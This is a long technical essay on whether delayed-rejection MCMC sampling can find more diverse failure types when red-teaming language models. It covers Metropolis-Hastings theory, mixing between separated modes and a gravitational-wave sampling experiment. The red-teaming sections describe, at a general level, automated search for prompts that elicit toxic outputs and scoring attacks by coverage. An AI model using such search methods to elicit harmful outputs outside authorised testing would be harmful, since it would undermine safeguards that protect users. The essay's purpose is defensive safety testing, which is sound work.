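# Delayed-rejection MCMC as a way to find diverse failures when red-teaming a language model

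## Red-teaming as a sampling problem, and why Markov chains get stuck

Red-teaming means attacking an AI system to find its faults before somebody else does. The US standards agency NIST, in its glossary entry *artificial intelligence red-teaming*, describes a structured search for flaws and vulnerabilities, often under controlled conditions and with the system's developers. With a language model, testers look for harmful or unwanted outputs and the prompts that produce them. People do some of this by hand, but programs do more and more of it because the space of possible prompts is far too large for people to search.

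Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) is a family of algorithms, dating from 1953, for drawing samples from probability distributions that nobody can sample directly. Each algorithm takes a random walk through the possible outcomes, following rules that make it visit each outcome in proportion to its probability in the long run. If a tester can write down a distribution that gives harmful outputs higher probability, MCMC can in principle draw examples from it. However, these walks tend to get stuck around one cluster of likely outcomes. Delayed rejection is one of several remedies, in which the algorithm tries another move after one is rejected. Nobody seems to have published a test of it on red-teaming.

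### Why one kind of failure is not enough

A red team can produce several kinds of findings. OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* separates an issue (such as hate speech) from examples of it and from the attacks that elicit it. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025), following Inie and colleagues' interviews with practitioners, lists the aims as finding the limits of a model's capabilities, producing edge cases that reveal unexpected behaviour, and discovering risks before they appear in real use. Collecting a hundred examples of the same fault does little to achieve any of these aims.

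The usual score, attack success rate, is the share of attempts that succeed, and it can hide exactly that repetition. He, Mitra and colleagues (2026), in *ASPIRE*, built an automated red-teamer for agents, meaning language models that act through tools such as email. One component of it looks for new weaknesses and another works on promising ones. They counted a vulnerability as distinct only if it differed from the others in its consequence, its method or its point of entry. With only the second component running, 45.5% of tests succeeded, and they exposed 24 distinct vulnerabilities. With only the first, the success rate fell to 40.0% and the count rose to 81. Anyone ranking the two by success rate would have picked the one that found less than a third as much. (Both together reached 52.4% and 96, so the aims don't have to conflict.)

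Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *AutoPI*, use an inequality to argue for broad testing. They sort attacks into classes and consider how often the model survives a best-effort attacker who uses only one class. The model's robustness is the lowest of these survival rates, since an attacker needs only one thing that works. A test that leaves out some classes takes the minimum over fewer rates, so it can overestimate robustness but not underestimate it. The gap can be large. They cite a Google DeepMind result in which Gemini 3.8 Flash survived a general adaptive attacker in 60% of scenarios at 150 attempts, but only 36% when the attacker was limited to a single technique.

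Developers also train models on successful attacks, but human red-teamers cannot produce enough examples, or varied enough ones, for this purpose, according to OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026). Repetitive examples can make a model more vulnerable. Damianakis and Psounis report an experiment in which adding machine-generated attacks that clustered on two templates to the training data raised the success rate of an unseen family of attacks from 25.7% to 30.7%.

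These counts mostly concern ways of attacking. *Exposing Long-Tail Safety Failures in Large Language Models* (2026) raises the same worry about the model's outputs, since a batch of unsafe responses may cover distinct failures or only a few similar behaviours. Here, a failure type is a distinct kind of harmful output, as a person would classify it. Coverage is the number of failure types that a search finds, however often each one appears.

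### Two meanings of "mode"

In statistics, a mode is a peak of a distribution, an outcome more probable than its neighbours. People who write about red-teaming use the word in that sense and also to mean a kind of attack or failure. *Learning Diverse Attacks on Large Language Models for Robust Red-Teaming* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2024) uses it both ways. The paper aims to identify "many modes of attack", and it warns that a badly weighted search will drift to "spurious modes of the toxicity classifier", which are peaks of a score. It is safer to use "mode" only for a peak and "failure type" for a kind of attack or failure.

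A sampler that is good at moving between modes will find new failure types only to the extent that the types occupy different modes, which is not guaranteed. The same wrong drug dose written in English and in French is one failure, but the two versions would probably occupy well-separated modes, because a half-translated sentence is improbable text. Conversely, changing one word can turn an insult against one group into an insult against another. A safety team might well count those as two failures, though the texts are nearly identical.

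Some methods score diversity using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that place texts of similar meaning close together. *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* (2025) points out that spreading attacks out in embedding space does not necessarily produce different attack styles or categories of risk.

Text adds a further complication because "neighbour" has no fixed meaning. *MCMC Methods for Multi-modal Distributions* (Łatuszyński, Moores and Stumpf-Fétizon, 2025), a handbook chapter on sampling between separated peaks, notes that a maximum in a discrete space is local only relative to the moves the algorithm can make. Changing the editing moves therefore changes the modes but not the failure types. Most of the case for using a mode-hopping sampler in red-teaming depends on whether the modes correspond to failure types, which is an empirical question.

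### The Metropolis-Hastings rule

A sampler's target density, written π, is the distribution it should draw from. For red-teaming, Lee and colleagues use a target over prompts that is the product of two factors. One rises with the probability that a classifier labels the model's replies toxic, and the other with how natural the prompt is, as measured by a reference language model. Exponents set the relative weight of the two. They train a second model to draw from this target, as an alternative to reinforcement learning, which tends to collapse onto a few high-scoring prompts. An MCMC sampler would not need this training, because it would only have to evaluate the product for each prompt it tried.

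That product is not yet a probability. To make it one, somebody would have to divide it by its total over all possible prompts, and with a vocabulary of 50,000 word-pieces there are about 10^94 texts of just twenty pieces. Nobody can compute that sum. The Metropolis-Hastings (MH) rule makes it unnecessary. Metropolis and colleagues published the first version in 1953 and Hastings extended it in 1970, as Siems (2019) recounts in *Markov Chain Monte Carlo on Finite State Spaces*. One step goes like this:

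1. From the current state x, draw a candidate y from a proposal distribution q(x, y), which the user chooses.
2. Compute the acceptance probability α(x, y) = min{1, π(y) q(y, x) / [π(x) q(x, y)]}.
3. Move to y with that probability. Otherwise stay at x, and count x once more as a sample.

Because π enters only as a ratio, the unknown total cancels. If the sampler is as likely to suggest y from x as x from y, the two q terms also cancel, leaving only π(y)/π(x). The sampler then always accepts a move to higher π and sometimes accepts a move to lower π. Otherwise, the q terms reduce the chance of accepting a move that the sampler suggests more often than its reverse.

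The formula looks arbitrary until one sees what it secures, a condition called detailed balance. Write P(x, y) for the chance that the chain actually goes from x to y in one step. Detailed balance requires, for every pair of states,

π(x) P(x, y) = π(y) P(y, x).

If a large crowd of walkers is spread over the states in the proportions π, detailed balance means that as many of them move from x to y at each step as from y to x, so the proportions stay the same. MH satisfies detailed balance because, for different x and y, P(x, y) = q(x, y) α(x, y), and multiplying by π(x) gives min{π(x) q(x, y), π(y) q(y, x)}, which is the same when x and y are swapped.

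Detailed balance keeps the chain at the target distribution once it is there. To get there from any starting point, the chain must also be able to reach every state and must not run in a fixed cycle. Siems proves that these conditions are enough on a finite space. However, the theorem guarantees convergence only in the limit, and a tester can run only a limited number of steps. According to *A First Course in Monte Carlo Methods* (2024), it is challenging, and often impossible, to tell whether a chain is close to its target distribution. Separate modes make this harder, because a chain that has visited only one of them can appear to have converged.

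### A chain with three states

The smallest example of the problem has two peaks, A and B, each with probability 0.49, and a valley V between them with probability 0.02. From A or B, the sampler always proposes V. From V, it proposes A or B with equal probability. The MH ratio for the move from A to V is (0.02 × 0.5) / (0.49 × 1) = 1/49. The ratio for the move back is 49, which the MH rule caps at 1.

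| Move | Chance of proposal | Chance of acceptance | Chance per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to V | 1 | 1/49 | 1/49 |
| V to A | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| V to B | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| B to V | 1 | 1/49 | 1/49 |

Detailed balance holds because the flow from A to V (0.49 × 1/49 = 0.01) equals the flow from V to A (0.02 × 1/2 = 0.01).

The sampler takes 100 steps on average to get from A to B. It needs 49 steps on average to enter V, and the next step takes it to A or B with equal probability. Each excursion therefore takes 50 steps on average, and half of them end where they began, so reaching B takes two excursions on average. In general, if the valley has probability v and the peaks share the rest equally, the average is 2/v steps. A valley with probability 0.0002 would mean 10,000 steps.

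If this chain starts at A and runs for thirty steps, it has a 54% chance of recording A every time. Someone who saw only that record could not tell that half the interesting probability lies elsewhere.

### Conductance and the spectral gap

Real valleys are many steps wide, and crossing them can take an excessive amount of computation. Most samplers propose states close to the current one. Łatuszyński and colleagues describe the crossing as a run of biased coin tosses. Each step down into the valley may be rejected, while the acceptance rule always accepts a symmetric proposal back up towards the old peak. A chain has to win many of these tosses in a row to reach the far side.

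Taking longer steps rarely helps in high dimensions, because a long step in a random direction nearly always lands somewhere improbable. For a standard random-walk sampler, the recommended step length therefore shrinks as the number of dimensions d grows, in proportion to 1/√d, which keeps the acceptance rate near 23.4%.

Two numbers make the argument exact. The first is conductance, which measures the worst bottleneck. For each split of the states into a set S and the rest, we divide the probability that flows out of S in one step, when the chain has its target distribution π, by π(S)(1 − π(S)). The conductance κ is the smallest value over all splits. In the three-state chain, the worst split separates A from the other two states, so κ = 0.01 / (0.49 × 0.51), about 0.040.

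The second number is the spectral gap. The chances of each move form a matrix. One of its eigenvalues is always 1 and corresponds to the target, and the gap is 1 minus the largest absolute value among the others. The gap governs mixing, the speed at which the influence of the starting point fades. *Conditions for rapid mixing of parallel and simulated tempering on multimodal distributions* (2009) gives a bound: after n steps, the remaining distance from the target is at most a constant times (1 − gap)^n. The eigenvalues of the three-state chain are 1, 48/49 and −1/49, so its gap is 1/49. If the chain starts at A, the chance of finding it at A minus the chance of finding it at B is exactly (48/49)^n, and this difference takes about 34 steps to halve.

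For chains with detailed balance, the gap is always smaller than κ. (There is also a lower bound, κ²/8, if we ignore negative eigenvalues.) The upper bound is useful here because a single bad bottleneck is enough to prove that a chain is slow. Łatuszyński and colleagues apply it by cutting the space at the lowest point of the valley. The chain can cross the cut from nearby states, which hold almost no probability, or by a long jump from farther away, which a local proposal almost never makes. In many problems, the probability of both kinds of crossing shrinks exponentially as the dimension grows or the peaks move apart, so the running time grows exponentially.

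In practice, a stuck chain explores its first mode thoroughly and leaves it only much later. *Simple Conditions for Metastability of Continuous Markov Chains* (2018) gives conditions under which, for strongly separated modes, the spectral gap follows the worst-case conductance. Under these conditions, the gap depends on the rate at which the sampler crosses between modes and hardly at all on how well it moves within each one.

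Some samplers do without detailed balance, the requirement that traffic between any two states be equal in both directions, but in this example that can at most double how often the chain crosses the valley. By a theorem of Kac, the average time between visits to a state is one divided by its probability, whatever rule the chain follows. For V that is 50 steps, so any chain with this target that has to pass through V can cross at most once every 50 steps on average, compared with once every 100 for plain MH. A bigger improvement needs a move that skips the valley.

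### Moving, finding and sampling within

Crossing the valley is the first of three difficulties that Łatuszyński and colleagues identify in sampling from a distribution with several modes, and they find that all three get worse as the number of dimensions grows. Jumping between peaks doesn't easily avoid the difficulty, even when the peaks' locations are known, because a jump must also land in the right sort of place. Suppose the target is a standard bell curve in every dimension, and the jump proposal is centred correctly but has a variance 10% too large. Their formula gives such a jump a spectral gap of about 1/117 in 100 dimensions and roughly 1/(5 × 10^20) in 1,000 dimensions.

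The second difficulty is finding the modes. A sampler that keeps no list of where it has been must find a mode each time it moves to one, so a chain that leaves A for B has to find A again to return. Other methods first build a list of modes, typically by climbing from scattered starting points to the nearest peak. At least one starting point must lie on the slopes of each peak, and according to the chapter, there is no known satisfactory theory of how to ensure this or how hard it is. Discrete spaces, including text, also have no gradient to climb.

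The third is sampling efficiently within each mode. Peaks differ in width and shape, and a step length that suits a broad peak overshoots a narrow one. A mismatch in shape alone can have a fairly small effect. By the chapter's approximate formula, a proposal fitted to a round peak needs about 1.7 times as many steps on a peak that is ten times longer in half its dimensions, provided the overall step length has been retuned. This retuning is awkward because the right step length changes whenever the chain moves to a different peak.

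A statistician estimating an average has to overcome all three, because the estimate is wrong unless each mode gets its proper share of the samples. A red-teamer who cares about coverage needs only a few examples of each failure type, in any proportions, so poor sampling within a mode is mostly tolerable unless that mode holds several failure types. But finding the modes is just as hard for the red-teamer. In the three-state chain, anyone who already knows about B can have the sampler propose it directly after a rejected move to V, which is delayed rejection in its simplest form. With a language model, the second proposal would have to reach failures that nobody has located yet.

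## How delayed rejection works

After rejecting a proposal, a delayed-rejection sampler makes another, which may depend on where the rejected one landed. Tierney and Mira introduced the idea in *Some adaptive Monte Carlo methods for Bayesian inference* (1999) while looking for samplers that adjust using information gathered during a run. Mira's *On Metropolis-Hastings algorithms with delayed rejection* (2001) gave a formula for any number of attempts. Green and Mira's *Delayed rejection in reversible jump Metropolis-Hastings* (2001) extended the method to problems where the number of unknowns can change.

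Green and Mira were concerned with tuning. If a chain keeps rejecting proposals in one region, the proposal distribution is probably a poor fit for that region. Making a second proposal of a different kind saves the user from tuning everything in advance. Using the second attempt to reach another mode is more ambitious and requires more of the proposals.

### One step with two attempts

Suppose the chain is at x. One step goes like this:

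1. Draw a candidate y₁ from the first proposal distribution q₁(x, y₁), and accept it with the usual MH probability α₁(x, y₁).
2. If the chain rejects y₁, draw another candidate y₂ from a second distribution q₂(x, y₁, y₂), which may depend on both x and y₁.
3. Accept y₂ with probability α₂(x, y₁, y₂), given below. Otherwise stay at x and count it once more.

The user is free to choose q₂. Haario, Laine and colleagues, in *DRAM*, try a large step first and then a scaled-down version of it, assuming that the first step was probably too long. Moursy and Pol (2026), in *A Delayed Rejection Reversible Jump Markov Chain Monte Carlo Method*, instead continue from the rejected proposal. Their sampler samples maps of the sky with pixels of different sizes, and a typical move splits one pixel into four. If the chain rejects a split, the second attempt makes a further split on the rejected map. The chain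 can therefore move two levels of resolution at once, even if the map in between is improbable, which makes this the more interesting choice for crossing regions of low probability.

The second acceptance probability is

α₂(x, y₁, y₂) = min{1, [π(y₂) q₁(y₂, y₁) (1 − α₁(y₂, y₁)) q₂(y₂, y₁, x)] / [π(x) q₁(x, y₁) (1 − α₁(x, y₁)) q₂(x, y₁, y₂)]}.

The denominator describes the trip from x to y₂ by way of the rejected y₁, and the numerator describes the same trip in reverse.

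| Factor | Outward trip (denominator) | Return trip (numerator) |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the starting state | π(x) | π(y₂) |
| Chance of proposing y₁ first | q₁(x, y₁) | q₁(y₂, y₁) |
| Chance of rejecting y₁ | 1 − α₁(x, y₁) | 1 − α₁(y₂, y₁) |
| Chance of then proposing the other end | q₂(x, y₁, y₂) | q₂(y₂, y₁, x) |

(Anyone implementing this should check which way up the proposal ratios go. Kumbhare and Shahmoradi (2020), in *MatDRAM*, print them inverted, which does no harm when every proposal is as likely as its reverse but would ruin a sampler with lopsided proposals.)

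### Where the second acceptance rule comes from

*Delayed rejection Hamiltonian Monte Carlo for sampling multiscale distributions* (Modi, Barnett and Carpenter, 2021) explains how the rule follows from detailed balance. A step can end in three ways: the chain accepts y₁, accepts y₂, or rejects both. Moves to y₁ already balance because α₁ is the ordinary MH probability. Rejecting both leaves the chain where it was, which needs no balancing. Only moves to y₂ still have to be balanced.

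Write D for the denominator of the formula and N for the numerator. The flow from x to y₂ through a particular rejected y₁ is D × α₂(x, y₁, y₂). The return flow starts at y₂, proposes the same y₁, rejects it, and then proposes and accepts x, so it equals N × α₂(y₂, y₁, x). We need

D × α₂(x, y₁, y₂) = N × α₂(y₂, y₁, x).

If the outward acceptance probability is min{1, N/D}, the same rule gives min{1, D/N} for the return path, so the flow in each direction is min{D, N}. At least one of the two probabilities is always 1, so no valid rule that matches the paths in this way can accept more often. Summing the flows over every possible y₁ gives detailed balance between x and y₂.

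Matching the flows path by path is stricter than necessary, since detailed balance only requires the total flows between x and y₂ to be equal in each direction. But those totals are usually impossible to compute, because the chain may be able to get from x to y₂ through a great many rejected points. The path-by-path rule needs only the y₁ that the chain actually tried. Green and Mira's more general version also allows the return trip to pass through a different rejected point, as long as a reversible mapping pairs each outward path with one return path.

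### The rejected point has to make sense from both ends

The formula simplifies nicely if the proposals are symmetric and the second attempt starts from y₁, using the same proposal distribution as the first. All the q terms cancel, leaving

α₂ = min{1, [π(y₂) − π(y₁)] / [π(x) − π(y₁)]},

or zero if y₂ is no more probable than y₁. The rule compares how far each end rises above the point in the valley. If the two ends are equally high, the chain always accepts the second proposal, however deep the valley is. In plain MH, by contrast, the chain would first have had to accept y₁.

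A long second jump often fails for a different reason. Suppose a one-dimensional target has two identical peaks, centred at 0 and 10, and the first proposal is a normal distribution around the current state with standard deviation 1. The chain is at 0 and rejects a proposal at 1. The second attempt then jumps 10 units to the left or right with equal probability, and lands on 10. The target density is the same at 0 and 10, but the acceptance probability also depends on the return trip, which would have to begin by proposing 1 from 10, nine standard deviations away. The ratio q₁(10, 1)/q₁(0, 1) is e^(−40), so the chain accepts the move about four times in 10^18.

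Green and Mira's version can fix the problem in this example. If the return trip goes through 11 instead of 1, the first proposal is one unit to the right in both directions, all the factors match, and the chain always accepts the jump. But the sampler's designer has to come up with this mapping, and it works here because the two peaks have the same shape.

A similar mismatch appears in high dimensions even without a valley. Bédard, Douc and Moulines, in *Scaling Analysis of Delayed Rejection MCMC Methods*, found that the probability of rejecting the second proposal tends to 1 as the number of dimensions grows. *A Brief Review of Optimal Scaling of the Main MCMC Approaches* (2014) attributes this result to the case where the two candidates are drawn independently. This happens because two independent steps of the same length are nearly perpendicular in high dimensions, so y₁ is about √2 times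 as far from y₂ as it is from x. With normal proposals, that reduces the q₁ ratio to roughly e^(−d/2) in d dimensions, or 2 × 10^(−22) in 100 dimensions.

Making the second step a tenth as long raises the ratio to about 0.6. This helps explain why a smaller second step is popular, but such a short step is of little use for crossing a valley. The other option is to let the second candidate depend on the first. The same review finds that the best acceptance rate is then 23.4% at both attempts, and suggests that the sampler may not be learning much from the first rejection.

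### More than two attempts

The same reasoning extends to any number of attempts. If the chain has rejected y₁ up to yᵢ₋₁, it accepts the next candidate yᵢ with probability min{1, Nᵢ/Dᵢ}, where

Dᵢ = π(x) × q₁(x, y₁) × q₂(x, y₁, y₂) × … × qᵢ(x, y₁, …, yᵢ) × [1 − α₁(x, y₁)] × … × [1 − αᵢ₋₁(x, y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁)],

and Nᵢ is the same expression with the whole list of states reversed, so that it starts at yᵢ and ends at x. With i = 1 this is the ordinary MH rule, and with i = 2 it is the rule above.

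Haario and colleagues give a shortcut for the outward side: Dᵢ = qᵢ(x, y₁, …, yᵢ) × (Dᵢ₋₁ − Nᵢ₋₁). They also note that each attempt satisfies detailed balance separately, so the user can stop after any fixed number of attempts or toss a coin after each rejection to decide whether to try again.

The reverse move gets harder to propose as the number of stages grows. Starting from y₃, for example, the first proposal distribution has to produce y₂, and the second has to produce y₁. In *Delayed Rejection schemes for efficient Markov chain Monte Carlo sampling*, Trias, Vecchio and Veitch (2009) wanted to analyse gravitational-wave data by making one big jump towards another mode and then several small steps to explore around it. In the reverse move, the distribution designed for big jumps has to produce a small step. They warn that, without careful rules for choosing the proposals, the acceptance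 probability always tends to zero.

*Eryn* (2023), which presents a general-purpose sampler, says that computing requirements limit delayed rejection in practice, since each further attempt needs a new likelihood evaluation and the acceptance probabilities for the return trip. The new evaluation usually takes more computation, because the return probabilities reuse densities that the sampler has already computed. In red-teaming, that evaluation could mean running the target model and scoring its reply. Moursy and Pol found that a single retry was enough for their sampler to perform well.

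### A second attempt in the three-state chain

In the three-state chain, where peaks A and B each have probability 0.49, the plain sampler has a 1 in 49 chance of moving from a peak into the valley V at each step, and it takes 100 steps on average to get from one peak to the other.

Delayed rejection adds a second attempt. If the sampler rejects V from A, it proposes B, and if it rejects V from B, it proposes A. The numerator and denominator of the second-stage formula are both 0.49 × 1 × 48/49 × 1 = 0.48, so the chain always accepts this second proposal. From A, it therefore moves to V with probability 1/49 and directly to B with probability 48/49.

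Let h be the average number of steps from A to B. The first step from A ends at V with probability 1/49 and otherwise at B. From V, the next step goes to A or B with equal probability. So h = 1 + (1/49)(1 + h/2), which gives h = 100/97, or about 1.03 steps. Each step from A requires the density of V and, with probability 48/49, also the density of B. The whole crossing therefore takes about 2.02 density evaluations on average, compared with 100 for the plain chain.

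The factors for rejecting V cancel when the peaks are equal, but not when A and B have probabilities of 0.70 and 0.28. In that case, the chain rejects V 69 times out of 70 from A and 27 times out of 28 from B. An ordinary MH ratio for the jump from A to B would be 0.28/0.70 = 0.4, whereas the second-stage formula gives 0.27/0.69, about 0.391. Using 0.4 would send a flow of 0.276 from A to B and 0.27 back, so the chain would spend too much time at B.

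### Peskun's ordering

The main theoretical argument for delayed rejection is a theorem that Peskun published in 1973. It applies to two chains that have the same target and satisfy detailed balance. If one chain is at least as likely as the other to make every possible move between different states, then averages computed from it have an asymptotic variance that is no larger, whatever quantity is averaged. (The asymptotic variance is the variance of the average multiplied by the number of steps, in the limit of a very long run.) Delayed rejection meets this condition because it keeps all the first-attempt moves and adds moves in some of the steps where the chain would otherwise have stayed in the same state.

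In the three-state chain, adding the second attempt reduces the variance of the estimated difference between the probabilities of A and B from 97 times what the same number of independent draws would give to 1/97 of it. The variance falls this far because the chain moves back and forth between the peaks so regularly that it spends almost exactly equal time at each.

That regularity also shows a limit of the theorem. The online notes *Markov chain Monte Carlo algorithms with sequential proposals* point out that a chain with a low asymptotic variance can still converge very slowly. The eigenvalues of the new chain are 1, −1/49 and −48/49, so its spectral gap is 1/49, the same as the plain chain's. If the new chain starts at A, it will probably be at A after ten steps and at B after eleven, and the effect of the starting point fades no faster than it did in the plain chain. Haario and colleagues'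 coin toss fixes this. If the sampler makes the second attempt after only half of its rejections, the gap rises to 48/49. The chain still reaches B in about two steps, though a red-teamer who only wants to find both peaks would do slightly better without the coin toss.

The more serious limit is computation. In her abstract, Mira claims a lower variance "on a sweep by sweep basis", meaning per step of the chain, but a step with two attempts can take twice as much computation as a step with one. Peskun's theorem therefore doesn't guarantee a gain for the same amount of computation, though one is possible. Modi and colleagues applied the method to Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a sampler that uses the slope of the density to make long moves, and retried with smaller step sizes after each rejection. On targets that are much narrower in some places than in others, they gained up to a factor of five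 for the same number of slope evaluations.

### When the sampler has to guess

So far, the second attempt has always proposed the other peak. Suppose instead that it proposes one of 1,000 places at random. One is the far peak, and the other 999 have zero density, so the chain always rejects them. From A, the chance of jumping straight to B is now 48/49 × 1/1,000 per step, and the average crossing takes 50/0.548 steps, or about 91. Nearly every step needs two density evaluations, so a crossing takes 98/0.548 evaluations on average, or about 179.

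| Second attempt | Steps from A to B | Density evaluations | Variance per step, relative to independent draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 100 | 97 |
| Far peak | 1.03 | 2.02 | 0.01 |
| Far peak, after half of rejections | 2.04 | 3.02 | 1 |
| Random guess among 1,000 places | 91 | 179 | 88 |

Peskun's theorem holds in the last row, since 88 is less than 97. But each step takes 1.96 evaluations on average, so for the same number of evaluations the variance is nearly 80% higher than the plain chain's.

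This seems to contradict Trias and colleagues, who derive a formula showing that delayed rejection always reduces the variance for a fixed amount of computing time. But they compare it with a standard chain that also makes the bold, rarely accepted proposals and records a repeated state each time one fails. Delayed rejection does better because it makes the same proposals without the repeats. They leave out a chain that never makes the bold proposals, and that chain is the best choice in this example.

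With a blind guess among n places, the crossing takes 98/(0.5 + 48/n) evaluations, which is fewer than the plain chain's 100 only if n is below 100. For a valley of any probability v, guessing takes fewer evaluations only if n is below 2/v, the number of steps the plain chain needs to cross. With a valley of probability 0.0002, for example, the plain chain needs 10,000 steps, and guessing among 1,000 places would reduce this to about 1,820 evaluations. For text, a uniform guess among the roughly 10^94 texts of twenty word-pieces would be hopeless unless an enormous number of them were acceptable destinations.

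Most of the benefit therefore comes from what the designer already knows about the target. Trias and colleagues say that their method assumes a rough idea of the typical distances between peaks, and Haario and colleagues say that success depends largely on choosing at least one of the proposals well. The knowledge doesn't have to be exact. In the three-state chain, a hint that narrowed the 1,000 places down to ten would reduce the evaluations needed to reach B from 179 to about 18.

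## What delayed rejection has achieved between separated modes

Kumbhare and Shahmoradi describe delayed rejection as particularly useful when deep valleys separate the modes of a target distribution. Trias and colleagues ran the main experiment on this, searching simulated data for a gravitational wave. Their delayed-rejection sampler crossed the valleys, but they knew roughly how far apart the modes were, and a simpler sampler was also good at finding the highest one.

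### A signal with false peaks

The data are simulated output from the Laser Interferometer Space Antenna (LISA), a planned detector that will orbit the Sun. The source is a pair of dead stars circling each other, and its signal is almost a pure tone. Seven numbers describe the signal: its frequency, its amplitude, two angles for the source's position in the sky, and three more for orientation and phase. The noise level is an eighth unknown. The target density is the probability of each combination of these eight values, given the data.

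LISA's yearly orbit shifts the signal's observed frequency up and down, so a slightly wrong frequency estimate can fit the data quite well if the sky position is also slightly wrong. The target therefore has a row of false peaks on either side of the true one, spaced roughly one cycle per year apart in frequency.

A plain sampler had already failed to search these peaks reliably. In *Markov chain Monte Carlo searches for Galactic binaries*, Trias, Vecchio and Veitch (2008) ran three ordinary chains on the same data set from different starting points. One found the right answer, one settled on a false peak and one did not converge. They submitted no result for that data set and turned to delayed rejection.

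### One long jump and many short steps

The new sampler usually runs as an ordinary MH chain, but occasionally it tries a jump about as long as the distance between neighbouring peaks. The jump rarely lands near the top of another peak, because the frequency and both sky angles have to be right at once. So if the chain rejects the landing point, the sampler tries many short steps around it, and the chain crosses the valley if it accepts one of them.

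The obvious way to use delayed rejection here is to make the first proposal always long and later ones always short. This almost never accepts a move, because the reverse path would have to start with a short step and end with a long one.

Trias and colleagues fix this by allowing both kinds of step at every attempt. They draw each frequency from a mixture of three normal distributions, where the middle one produces short steps and the two on either side produce long jumps. The first attempt uses the middle distribution 15% of the time and later attempts use it 95% of the time, so the sampler still usually jumps first and explores afterwards.

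The repair has a price. Let a be the chance of a short step at the first attempt and b the chance at later ones. If the three Gaussians are far apart, the two mismatched proposals multiply the acceptance ratio by a factor whose logarithm is on average

(a − b) × log[(1/a − 1) / (1/b − 1)].

With a = 0.15 and b = 0.95, this is −3.7, a factor of about 1/42. The Gaussians in the experiment overlap somewhat, which makes the loss smaller. As a approaches 0 and b approaches 1, the loss approaches infinity, as in the obvious version.

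They consider losses of about this size acceptable, depending on how much higher the main peak is than the others. When a chain moves from a false peak to a much higher true one, the ratio of the two densities can make up for a factor of 1/42. It can't do so between peaks of equal height, which matters for red-teaming because a tester may want to move between failures that score equally well.

### Why the exploration has to be blind

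Trias and colleagues show that working uphill after a long jump, by centring each new proposal on the best point found so far, also destroys the acceptance probability. On the outward trip, the sampler would start among poor points and finish among good ones. The return trip visits the same points in the opposite order, so the sampler would reach the good points early, centre its proposals on them, and then have little chance of proposing the poor ones.

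Even a small mismatch matters because its effect compounds with every attempt. In the experiment, the short steps have a standard deviation of 0.45 cycles per year. By the paper's formula, if the proposals for the outward and return trips are centred 0.1 cycles per year apart, each attempt multiplies the acceptance ratio by about 0.97. Over 1,000 attempts, these factors multiply to roughly 10^(−13).

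Centring every proposal on the landing point fails for the same reason, since the return trip would have a different landing point. Centring each proposal on the previous one avoids this problem but produces a random walk. The paper instead centres each proposal on the average of all the points visited since the jump. This average is nearly the same in both directions and settles close to the landing point. Some loss remains, a factor of about e^(−2), or 1/7, at the paper's settings, but it hardly grows after the first hundred attempts.

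The sampler therefore uses the densities it computes along the way only to decide whether to stop. It draws points around one spot until one is good enough or it has tried 2,000. This is awkward for red-teaming, where an attacker would normally want to build on the most promising attempt.

### What the experiment found

The sampler began a delayed-rejection sequence with probability 0.001 at each step and allowed up to 2,000 attempts per sequence. A thousand steps therefore needed about 999 + 2,000 = 2,999 density evaluations, roughly three times as many as a plain chain. The return trips needed no extra evaluations, but a full sequence still involved calculating about two million terms, even when earlier results were reused.

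One experiment compared this delayed-rejection sampler with two plain chains. Chain A tried a long jump with probability 0.001 at each step, and chain B with probability 2/3. All three started on a false peak. Chain B and the delayed-rejection chain moved efficiently between peaks, while chain A needed 20 times as many steps to reach the main peak.

They also measured autocorrelation times, which show how slowly the samples in a chain become independent of each other. For a given number of steps, the variance of an average is proportional to this time.

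| | Chain A: rare jumps | Chain B: frequent jumps | Delayed rejection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluations per 1,000 steps | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,999 |
| Autocorrelation time for frequency, in steps | 1,112 | 3,089 | 881 |
| The same, in evaluations | 1,112 | 3,089 | 2,642 |

Delayed rejection performs best per step, but per evaluation it beats chain B by only 14%, and chain A has less than half the variance of delayed rejection. For one of the two sky angles, delayed rejection and chain B perform almost equally.

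The autocorrelation times leave out the period before each chain reached the main peak, so they make chain A look better than it was, because it took a long time to get there. Delayed rejection reached the main peak with about a seventh of chain A's computation, even though each of its steps took three times as much. Trias and colleagues conclude that it is the best choice for both finding the peaks and measuring them accurately with a single chain. That is fair for their purpose, but a red-teamer who cares about coverage has little use for low variance. For finding peaks, chain B makes just as many exploratory proposals per evaluation and is simpler.

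Trias, Vecchio and Veitch (2009) make much the same point in their follow-up paper, *Studying stellar binary systems with the Laser Interferometer Space Antenna*. They write that a standard chain with the same odds of a long jump would explore the peaks equally well, but with much more correlated samples. They also estimate that a chain with rare jumps, like chain A, would explore 1,000 times less at that paper's settings. The gain measured in the first experiment was only 20, although the sampler made 2,000 exploratory proposals for each of chain A's long jumps. Part of the shortfall probably comes from losses on the return trip, and part from excursions that land in a bad place and waste all their attempts there. Chance may also play a part, since the comparison shows only one chain per method and the wait for a rare jump varies a lot.

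The experiment did not include parallel tempering, which links chains running on flattened versions of the target, though the paper mentions that the method had recently worked well on this kind of signal.

### The distance between peaks was known

The long jumps worked because the designers knew how long to make them. In the follow-up paper, Trias and colleagues simulated 500 signals with random properties and measured how far the second-highest peak lay from the highest. In frequency, the distance was mostly between 0.75 and 1.75 cycles per year, whatever the frequency of the signal, so they centred the long jumps at 1.25 cycles per year. The peaks are spaced this way because LISA goes round the Sun once a year.

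This knowledge greatly narrowed the search. The organisers of the data challenge had said only that the signal lay somewhere in a band 0.002 hertz wide, or about 63,000 cycles per year, but a sampler on one of the signal's peaks had to look only about one cycle per year to either side for the next. Delayed rejection also didn't have to find the right part of the band. In the 2008 attempt, Trias and colleagues did that separately, by cutting the band into 1,000 overlapping pieces and running a chain in each. In the follow-up paper, they switched delayed rejection on only after an initial period, when most of the chains had already settled on a true or false peak.

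Knowing the spacing was not always enough. The follow-up paper tested data with three and five sources, which have 22 and 36 unknowns. In the five-source test, one chain settled on the opposite side of the sky from the true source. Chains that had already found a source also made it hard for other chains to move past them in frequency. To get past them, the sampler needed extra jumps across a large part of the allowed range. It also needed jumps between sky positions that are hard to tell apart in LISA data.

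Nobody has a comparable rule for language models. A tester could measure the distances between known failures in some embedding, but nothing like the yearly orbit guarantees that the next failure will lie at a similar distance.

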